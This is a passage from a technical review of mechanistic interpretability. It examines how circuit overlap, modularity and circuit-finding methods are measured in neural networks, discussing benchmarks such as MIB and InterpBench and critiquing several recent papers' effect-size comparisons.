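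A second experiment used one operation twice. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d through separate inputs and outputs. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both. These are the accuracies for an ordinary feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
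|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give 1%. The inverted mask for c + d gave the opposite pattern, so the result is a clear double dissociation by the usual standards. The networks had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights, and would score as highly modular on any metric based on weight separation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same computation. They suspect that it is hard to train networks to route different data through one module.

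A mask can also mislead by picking out a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the full network doesn't. The search has a lot of freedom to assemble such a subnetwork because it makes a separate choice for every weight. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the search can achieve by selection alone. The inverted masks are better evidence because they test whether the full network keeps its ability when the subnetwork's weights are removed.

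### How much overlap to expect

Once two tasks each have a mask or a circuit, the overlap between them is easy to calculate. The Jaccard index divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either:

overlap = shared components / (size of A + size of B − shared components)

Differences in mask size limit this overlap. The mask for multiplication contained 3.8 times as many weights as the one for addition. Even if it had included every weight in the addition mask, the overlap would have been only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 in that case.

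Large circuits overlap by chance. Two random circuits with a and b components, drawn from a model with N components, share ab/N of them on average. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model's components, the average overlap is p²N components, or a fraction p of each circuit.

| Share of the model in each circuit | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
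| 90% | 0.82 |

An overlap of 0.8 is therefore well above chance for small circuits, but circuits that contain nearly all of a model's components would overlap about that much by chance. The random circuits should also match the real ones in component type and layer depth. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small each have 10 heads, all in the last four layers. Chance overlap is 0.04 if the random heads can come from anywhere in the model, and 0.12 if they must come from those four layers.

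Méloux and colleagues' repeated searches for the same task gave an average overlap of only 0.56. If circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.5 under a search that unstable, they may be as similar as the method can show. Component size also matters, as the contrast between Li and Subramani's head-level and neuron circuits showed.

### Reusing and combining circuits

If two tasks share a general operation, as Li and Subramani suggest, a score that counts overlap as entanglement will rate the model as less modular for reusing the same components in both. To distinguish reuse from entanglement, a researcher has to find out whether the shared components do the same job in both tasks.

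Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for the name task and a color task, which lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 25 of their most important heads. Four others were only in the name circuit and three only in the color circuit, so the overlap is 25 out of 32, or 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes among the model's 384 heads would have an overlap of about 0.04.

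The algorithms are also similar. As in the name task, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy an answer from the prompt. In place of the inhibition heads, three other heads direct the copying heads to the object the question is about. When the team blocked the input those three heads take from the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colors at random. Blocking the same input to random heads in those layers had no effect.

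The best evidence for reuse came from an intervention on the heads that only the name task uses. During the color task, the inhibition heads were active but sent an unclear signal. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, and accuracy on the color task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Later heads changed as expected from the name-task circuit. The overlap of 0.78 doesn't by itself show that the shared heads do the same thing in both tasks, but the intervention probably would not have helped if they did different things in the two tasks.

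But both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so the study can't show how far reuse extends beyond copying. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Heads selected on symbolic problems also had effects on problems in ordinary language, but both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or just help produce the answer.

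If circuits are reusable parts, it should be possible to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or repeating its last symbol ("echo"). They found a circuit of neurons for each operation using a method similar to weight masking, but applied to activations. Every circuit for a single-string operation closely matched the full model on its own task, with a faithfulness above 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several also worked on related tasks. The circuits for echo and for repeating the whole string could both copy, which makes sense because both operations include copying. Merging circuits also produced subnetworks that could perform operations that none of the original circuits covered.

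Cross-task scores like these are easy to inflate. For a string of ten symbols, the correct outputs for copying and echoing match on the first ten symbols and differ only after that. A circuit that can only copy would therefore score very well on echo if the score averaged over every position. To address this, Mondorf and colleagues also computed a score using only the positions where the two correct outputs differ.

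A low cross-task score is also ambiguous. In the test of the copy circuit on echo, the neurons outside the circuit were held at their average values from copy prompts. Those averages may indicate that the operation is copying, so the circuit could fail because of this incorrect signal rather than because it lacks the right neurons. Repeating the test with averages over all ten operations would help distinguish these explanations.

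### When separate modules do separate jobs

The studies above look for modules in networks that weren't designed to have them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead built networks with separate modules and measured whether each module took on a separate function.

Their network has two groups of 25 recurrent neurons. Each group sees one handwritten digit. Which of the two digits the network has to report depends on whether both are odd or both even, or one of each. A group could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other group a single bit, odd or even. Connections inside each group are complete, and the researchers control the fraction p of possible connections between the groups. This fixes the structural modularity:

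Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as p approaches 0.

To measure specialization, they trained a probe to read each digit from each group and rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A group's specialization is the score for its own digit minus the score for the other group's digit. Suppose the probe reads these digits with 95% and 60% accuracy, and guessing is right 10% of the time. The rescaled scores are then 0.94 and 0.56, and the specialization is 0.39 (calculated before rounding). They also measured specialization by ablating a group and by using correlations in its activity, and all three measures showed the same pattern.

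Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only close to the maximum. The formula helps explain why. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a p of 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is a lot for carrying one bit. With a single connection in each direction, Q is 0.498. The number of connections is more informative than Q in this network, because almost all the differences that matter for specialization fall between a Q of 0.4 and 0.5, and a reader who saw only Q would regard very different networks as about equally modular.

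The groups also specialized more when the two digits were independent than when they were often the same, and more when neurons and connections were scarce. If both groups saw both digits, they specialized mainly when one group was too small to recognize both. While the network ran, specialization dropped as soon as densely connected groups exchanged information, so a probe at the last step would miss their initial specialization.

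The score also failed to detect one kind of division of labor. When each group had its own output, one often came to determine the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding group needed information about both digits, so the score classified it as unspecialized.

This is a toy example, and real networks have many more than two functions to separate, but it's still a good reason not to infer function from structure. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* found that separate functions can even develop before separate wiring, as they did in recurrent networks trained to keep the information in two groups of neurons separate.

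In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. The experts are separate by construction, but they may not specialize in different tasks, such as arithmetic and spelling. To test this, an evaluator could ablate each expert and measure how much performance drops on several tasks. The result depends on the ablation method. Setting an expert's output to zero removes its contribution, while barring the router from choosing it lets another expert take its place, which can hide the drop in performance.

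### Training a network to be modular

If ordinary training produces only slightly modular networks, researchers can try to make them more modular. Filan and colleagues did this by changing only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the others by 0.6, and then trained as usual. In the pruned digit networks, this lowered the share of weight leaving a group from 74% to 48%, with accuracy still at about 98%. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks.

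They also tried penalizing a quantity that limits how low the n-cut can go. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Neither experiment tested whether the new groups had separate functions, and Béna and Goodman's results suggest that they might not.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) borrowed an idea from the brain, where long connections take more resources. Their method gives every neuron a position in space, penalizes weights more when they connect neurons that are farther apart, and swaps neurons' positions during training. On simple tasks such as symbolic formulas, the networks separated into parts that were visible in a drawing of the weights.

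Soligo and colleagues applied this to small networks that steer an agent around a grid, and tried to find the modules automatically. They scored each candidate module by its isolation:

isolation = weight inside the module / (weight inside + weight crossing its boundary)

For one of the triangles this is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Their second score measures how well groups based on the weights agree with groups based on correlated activity, corrected for chance. They merged modules whenever that raised the sum of the two scores, which avoided much of the trouble the standard algorithm had with layers.

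As the researchers increased the penalty, the networks that had to avoid moving obstacles split into independent modules, one for each direction of movement, and their success rate fell moderately. The researchers then changed the weights of individual modules and watched how the agent moved, which gave them evidence that a structural score can't provide.

In another task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and the modules never separated completely. Both modules kept using the input that identifies the target key, however strong the penalty was. Horizontal and vertical movement both depend on that input, so perfect isolation would have meant ignoring information the task requires.

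## Testing the metrics on models whose mechanism is known

When two metrics disagree about a circuit in GPT-2 small, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can instead test the metrics on networks they built themselves, whose mechanism they know. If a metric scores a false explanation above the true one on such a network, its scores on other networks are hard to trust.

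Suppose such a network has five edges, two of which are true, meaning they belong to the built-in circuit. A circuit-finding method ranks the edges in the order true, false, true, false, false. The true edge ranks higher in five of the six pairs of one true and one false edge, so the method scores 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers call this score the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A perfect ranking gets 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

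A model whose mechanism is known can be used to calibrate a method for finding circuits. Researchers can also use it to calibrate a faithfulness metric by scoring the true circuit alongside altered versions, such as one with an edge missing and one of the same size made of the wrong edges. The true circuit should get the best score.

### Building the test networks

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a compiled transformer and found that the true circuit depended on the type of ablation, so knowing the program isn't always enough to identify the circuit.

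Compiled networks are easy test cases because each contains only one program, with no other tasks to interfere and no backup heads. This may be why only compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. According to *Tracr*, the compiler will probably never compile a full language model.

Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took a middle route by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers. The training works roughly like this:

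1. Choose an algorithm and assign each of its steps to a component of the network.
2. Swap a component's activation between two inputs, and train the network to give the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.
3. Swap the activations of components outside the circuit, and train the network so that its answer doesn't change.

An earlier version of the method, without the third step, failed to produce networks that correctly implemented the circuits.

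The weights in these networks come from gradient descent, as in ordinary models, but each network has only one algorithm. The training also rewards the network for responding cleanly to swapped activations, which may make any metric based on patching look more reliable than it is. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in these networks won't give faithful results on leading language models. That warning seems reasonable, but success on these networks doesn't show that a method will work on a model with thousands of overlapping tasks.

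### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark knows

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, combines a network whose mechanism is known with four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and school science questions. MIB has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a particular variable inside an activation. The second track also includes questions about cities from RAVEL.

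| Part of the benchmark | What the score measures | Is the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in the specially trained network | Whether true edges rank above others (AUROC) | Yes |
| Circuits in the four language models | How closely circuits match the model (CMD) or how strongly they favor the right answer (CPR) | No |
| Variables in the language models | Whether swapping the variable has the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts | No, the algorithm is a hypothesis |

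The specially trained network performs a simplified version of the name task. It has six layers with four heads each, and its residual stream has 64 numbers per position, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. It is the only network on which we can check whether a method found the right circuit. The other scores rank methods by a standard that the benchmark's designers chose.

On average, the gradient-based method EAP-IG did best on the circuit track for the language models. But the ranking on the known circuit is quite different from the ranking on GPT-2 small:

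| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small, name task (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |

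Patching every edge gives exact effects instead of estimates. It had the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used fewer prompts, as the method is slow, and because the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Using fewer prompts isn't enough to explain the low score, since noise should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Something may have systematically ranked the true edges near the bottom, but with only one small network, the result could also be due to chance.

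Judged by CMD on GPT-2 small, mean ablation looks nearly ten times worse than replacing activations with values from another prompt, but it does slightly better on the known circuit. The CMD test itself uses values from another prompt, which favors methods that do the same, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without intervening, also does much better on the known circuit than you would expect from its CMD.

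These comparisons are only suggestive because the two columns come from different models. A direct calibration would also calculate CMD on the known-circuit network and check whether CMD and AUROC rank the methods in the same order. The benchmark's main results include only the AUROC for that network.

On the variable track, distributed alignment search scored highest, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, scores averaged over layers were 75% for the search, 68% for neurons, 64% for sparse autoencoder features and 53% for swapping the whole activation. As with RAVEL's own overall score, leaving the activations unchanged would score about 50%. The search trains its directions on the same kind of score that the benchmark reports, which explains part of its lead.

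A low score on this track is hard to interpret because the method may have failed or the model may lack the variable. For the carried 1 in addition, the search averaged 54% in Llama-3.1 8B and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance. Running the search on a network trained to carry would show what score to expect when the variable exists.

### Later submissions

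*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the benchmark's first open competition. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from four existing methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training prompts.

Both methods improved some scores. The averaged method raised the best CPR on the name task in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. CPR averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, so the circuits favored the right answer about 2.4 times as strongly as the whole model does, on average, and are not good copies of it. The sign-filtering method matched or beat most baselines on CMD, but it did worse than plain EAP on the color questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

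None of the submissions has a score on the known circuit. The competition therefore shows progress on CMD and CPR, but can't show whether the new methods are better at finding true circuits.

On the variable track, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler of its two methods raised the average for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%. It made almost no difference for the carried 1 (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

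### Many explanations that pass

Even when a network is small enough to examine completely, the usual tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then checked every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5.

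They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas of the depth they considered and found 159 ways to place them in the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas fit, although their intermediate steps differ.

The figure of 45,543 somewhat overstates the problem. It includes circuits that differ only by a harmless extra edge, and interpretations were tested only for fit to the activations, not by intervention. The 159 placements are more worrying because each had to pass interventions, and the count excludes redundant versions.

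As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer competing explanations than its size suggests.

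Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every intervention a researcher cares about, either will do. But someone who wants to disable a behavior by removing a component needs to know which explanation gives the correct location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions may not show where the network represents each variable.

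### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search rotates an activation, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another prompt, and rotates the result back. Causal abstraction, the theory behind it, also allows more complicated reversible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

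The swap makes this possible. Suppose a map splits each activation into a variable and a remainder. Swapping the variable combines one prompt's variable with another prompt's remainder, and usually no natural prompt produces that combination. The map can therefore turn the combination into any activation, including one that happens to produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested an algorithm for the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

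The maps worked on new prompts when the names had appeared in training, but failed when the names were new. An ordinary split into training and test prompts would not have revealed this problem, so an evaluator should hold out whole categories, such as names or sentence templates. The benchmark's private test set for the name task does this by using new names and objects.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the theory and hold that it needs an account of which maps are permitted. Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when some argued that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging maps by how they help with generalization and prediction. The test with new names supports this, because the map that fit everything in training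 predicted little beyond it. But the test doesn't establish how complicated a map may be if the model stores a variable nonlinearly.

Requiring a linear map doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". A direction halfway between the two lets a researcher change the verb by swapping in the subject's gender, although gender never affects the verb in the model. This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, except that here the direction that changes the output is active in normal use. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in trained models for verb agreement and two-digit addition, using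 maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Random models as a baseline

If a score is just as high on a network with random weights, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to features from sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They scored features by how well a language model's description of each one predicts when it is active, and the scores didn't distinguish trained models from random ones.

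A high score on a random model can be correct. A transformer with random weights still gives different words different activations, so it can contain a feature that is active on the word "river" and has an accurate description. The score measures whether people or models can describe the feature, not whether training produced it or the network uses it.

A random baseline can replace the model or the features. A random model shows how much of a score comes from the inputs and the method. Random features in a trained model show how much the feature-finding method contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines. If a feature set scores 0.80 in the trained model, 0.78 in a random model and 0.60 with random features, the method finds better features than random ones, but training the model adds little to the score.

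### Stating the assumptions

Inferring a model's mechanism from the measured effect of a patch requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these identification assumptions, a term from economics. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate dormant ones, and the output measure captures the behavior being studied.

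The audit checked whether ten papers stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. By the audit's criteria, none had a full test that could have refuted an assumption, though three had a partial one. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else must be true, three did so with caveats, and two kept the score separate from the causal claim. Those two, Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading patches and Canby and colleagues' paper on causal probing, are both about how such methods fail.

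Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. The two coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

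The coding can also miss good practice that goes by another name. For example, it records no test in Wang and colleagues' study of the name task that could have refuted an assumption. But they looked for signs that their circuit was incomplete, which tests the first assumption on the list, and the circuit failed that test.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. They accept that such sections could become a formality. The demand for a test or possible refutation is the most useful because it's the hardest to meet with standard wording. For a direction found by distributed alignment search, for example, authors could report its accuracy on unseen names and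 on a randomly initialized copy of the model, and say in advance which results would make them withdraw the claim.

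## Comparing effect sizes between two versions of a model

Suppose one model starts with a logit difference of 1, another starts with 5, and an ablation lowers both by 1.5. If there are only two possible answers, the first model's probability of choosing the right one falls from 73.1% to 37.8%, or about 35 percentage points. The second model's falls from 99.3% to 97.1%, or about 2 points. The effects are identical in logits but differ about sixteenfold in probability. As a share of the starting logit difference, they are 150% and 30%, a fivefold gap.

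Researchers compare effect sizes between versions of a model that differ in training, architecture, sparsity or fine-tuning. If ablations do more damage in one version, its functions may depend on fewer components, which would make it easier to interpret. But the same difference can also arise if the versions differ in confidence, skill or which attention heads perform which functions.

### A prediction loss at every layer

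An ordinary transformer gets its training signal only from the prediction it makes after the last layer. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained a small transformer to predict the next token after every layer, on the theory that layers which must each make progress have less room for backup components. The model has six layers (numbered from 0) of six heads each, and its loss is

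loss = final layer's loss + 0.1 × sum over earlier layers l of [(l + 1) / 6 × loss at layer l]

A control model with the same architecture, data and settings had only the first term. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer of each model and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Task | Cases | Heads zeroed | Supervised model | Control | Ratio |
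|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capitalization | 8 | 4 and 5 | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | 2 and 3 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | 4 and 5 | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The paper's headline result is that effects are 5 to 23 times larger with supervision at every layer. The 23-fold figure comes from Winograd schemas, sentences in which resolving a pronoun requires knowledge of the world. On these, the ablation slightly *raised* the average probability of the right answer in both models. The 95% confidence intervals for the change run from −0.38 to 3.12 points for the supervised model and from −0.12 to 0.23 for the control, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

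A ratio with a denominator this close to zero is almost meaningless. If the control's true average were 0.23, the top of its interval, the ratio would be 5. At 0.01 the ratio would be 115, and below zero it would be negative. The difference between the averages is 1.10 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Dividing each average by its standard deviation across cases (6.32 and 0.63 points) gives small standardized effects of about 0.18 and 0.08.

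The other two ratios depend on whether heads with the same number are comparable in the two models. Kerce labels heads 2 and 3 as "anchor" heads and heads 4 and 5 as "entity" heads in both. But the models were trained separately, so head 4 in one may not do the same job as head 4 in the other.

The paper's heatmap of effects across tasks suggests that the heads have different functions. The largest effect is in the control model, where zeroing heads 4 and 5 lowered the probability on the gender task by 3.3 points. In the supervised model, zeroing heads 2 and 3 lowered it by 2.0 points, so comparing the stronger pair in each model would reverse the gender result.

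The control's "entity" heads, 4 and 5, may just have the wrong label. Zeroing them changed gender by −3.3 points, capitalization by −0.7 and Winograd schemas by 0.0. Zeroing the same-numbered heads in the supervised model changed capitalization by −2.7, gender by −0.2 and Winograd schemas by +1.1. Each pair mostly affects one task, gender in the control and capitalization in the supervised model. Kerce interprets the control's pattern as entanglement because its "entity" heads affect gender more than capitalization, but mislabeling is a simpler explanation and fits the figures at least as well.

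The paper's capitalization effects are also inconsistent. They are −11.4 and −2.1 points in the table (a ratio of 5.4) but −2.7 and −0.7 in the heatmap (a ratio of 3.9). The appendices don't explain the difference. The table may give the capitalization effects as percentages of the starting probability, which would imply starting probabilities of about 24% and 33%. The 11.4 is described in the text as a loss of accuracy, but with eight cases accuracy can only change in steps of 12.5 points.

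Capitalization is still the best evidence for the claim. The supervised model has the larger effect in both versions. Scaling heads 4 and 5 from zero to 1.5 times their normal strength changed its capitalization smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as the control's. This is good evidence that these two heads affect capitalization in the supervised model. We can conclude much less about the control, where other heads may affect capitalization instead.

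### Whether a wider spread is evidence of modularity

Kerce's main argument is about the spread of the effects. An average near zero doesn't refute it, because the heads might help on some Winograd cases and hurt on others. In Kerce's account, the control's effects cluster around zero because other components compensate for the damage, while the supervised model's effects spread widely because nothing hides which cases depend on the heads. The standard deviations differ by a factor of ten, which is far too much to be due to chance in a sample of 50 cases.

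The difference in spread is therefore probably real for these two models, but it could have other causes, such as a difference in confidence. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the starting probability. If the supervised model typically gave the right answer a probability of 50% (a factor of 0.25) and the control gave it 2.6% (a factor of 0.025), the same spread in logits would produce a spread in probability about ten times as wide in the supervised model. Kerce doesn't report the starting probabilities.

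Compensation is also a less natural explanation than it sounds because the heads are in the last layer. Only that layer's MLP block and the final rescaling come after them, so no later attention head could take over. The control also settled on 42% of its predictions only at the end of the network, compared with 26% for the supervised model, so one might expect the control's last layer to matter more.

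Four experiments would help to separate these explanations:

1. Measure the effects in logits, on cases where the two models start with similar probabilities. If the spreads become similar, the original gap came from confidence.
2. Zero all 15 possible pairs of last-layer heads in each model. If arbitrary pairs also produce a wide spread in the supervised model, it is more fragile in general, which isn't the same as being more modular.
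3. Zero the heads while holding the last MLP block and the final rescaling at their normal values. If the control's spread then grows to match the supervised model's, compensation was hiding the damage.
4. Predict which cases will change before running the ablation, then check the prediction on reworded cases. Kerce writes that the paper's features predict this, but gives no figure for how well.

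### A small effect that looks like independence

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, make the opposite comparison, in which a smaller effect is supposed to be better. Their late-fusion model keeps the original token embeddings in a separate stream until the output. If this separates position from meaning, suppressing heads that track position should leave the model's processing of meaning intact.

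The test uses sentences like "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." The outcome is the attention from "it" to the tool minus the attention from "it" to the container, averaged over 58 prompts. A head counts as a recency head if its attention to the correct noun changes a lot when the two nouns swap places. Kerce and Fox suppressed the recency heads and expressed the change in the outcome as Cohen's d, which divides the change by the variation across prompts.

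| Model | Validation loss | Heads suppressed | Score before | Score after | Share lost | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 1.906 | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| Standard transformer | 1.811 | 3 | – | – | – | −0.298 |
| Channel-factored | 2.102 | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

The abstract contrasts d values of −0.158 and −0.672 and describes the second as "catastrophic entanglement in baselines". But −0.672 belongs to the channel-factored model, which has the highest loss of the four models trained and which the paper elsewhere treats as too constrained to learn properly. The standard transformer is the more relevant baseline, and its d is −0.298.

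The late-fusion model also had little preference to lose. Its score fell by 0.0050, with a d of −0.158, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the suppression had removed the preference completely, d would have been only −0.18, compared with about −1.0 for the channel-factored model. The late-fusion model lost 86% of its preference, a larger share than the channel-factored model lost, and the loss was statistically significant (p = 0.028). A small d therefore can't show that meaning is independent of the suppressed heads.

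Attention is also a doubtful outcome to measure, because attention weights show where a head takes information from, which may not change the model's answer. Suppressing a head's output in the last layer can't change attention anywhere else, because no attention comes after it. Five of the late-fusion model's seven recency heads are in the last two layers, while the channel-factored model's are in the third of six, so the effects of suppressing them can spread through three more layers.

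Yet when Kerce and Fox suppressed only the late-fusion model's top-ranked recency head, which is in the last layer, the score rose by 0.00215. The score therefore seems to include the suppressed head's own attention. If so, part of each measured effect comes from removing the suppressed heads from the total, not from changes in the rest of the model.

Position and meaning are also less cleanly separated than the paper suggests. The late-fusion model's best head for linking pronouns to nouns (layer 4, head 3) has a position-dependence score of 0.23, the second highest in that model and three times the threshold for a recency head. A better test would suppress the same number of heads at similar depths in each model and measure whether "key" still has a higher logit than "box" after "He used the".

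### Baseline skill and output confidence

A model that is already guessing has no accuracy to lose from an ablation, so a weak variant can look robust. The simplest remedy is to report each variant's score before the ablation and compare effects on prompts that both variants solve. Those prompts may be unusually easy, so researchers should also report the result on all prompts. Comparing checkpoints with equal validation loss also helps, though one variant may then have had more training than the other.

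Measuring effects in logit differences addresses the problem of output confidence and removes the sixteenfold gap in the opening example, but logits aren't a neutral scale either. Doubling every logit in a model makes its predictions more confident without changing their order. It also doubles every ablation effect measured in logits, but leaves the effect as a share of the starting logit difference unchanged. The comparison is fairly safe if one variant has the larger effect on both measures. If the measures disagree, as they do in the opening example, researchers who claim that the head matters "more" have to state which scale they are using.

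Dividing by the spread of random controls can cause a similar problem. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares ablations at several training checkpoints by how much more they raise the loss than ablating random sets of the same number of neurons does on average. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the random sets, because at later checkpoints a few of them include neurons whose ablation greatly raises the loss, and the spread keeps growing as the researchers draw more sets. A standardized effect could therefore shrink during training just because the controls became more variable.

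Each variant also needs several random draws for its control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random-head controls eight more times and found that an unexpectedly large control effect in the model Pythia 1B was mostly due to which heads were drawn. It recommends at least five draws whenever the control effect is large.

### Self-repair

Two heads, one in each variant, can make the same contribution but have different ablation effects. If each adds 2 logits to the right answer, and later components make up for 1.6 of those logits after ablation in one variant and 0.4 in the other, the measured effects are 0.4 and 1.6. This fourfold gap reflects a real difference in how the variants respond to damage, even though the heads normally contribute the same amount.

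Researchers can account for compensation by measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits alongside its ablation effect, then repeating the ablation with later components held at their normal outputs. They can also search for backups separately in each variant and ablate them together with the head. These measurements, rather than the ablation effect alone, are the main evidence for a claim like Kerce's that one kind of training reduces compensation.

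### Finding the matching component

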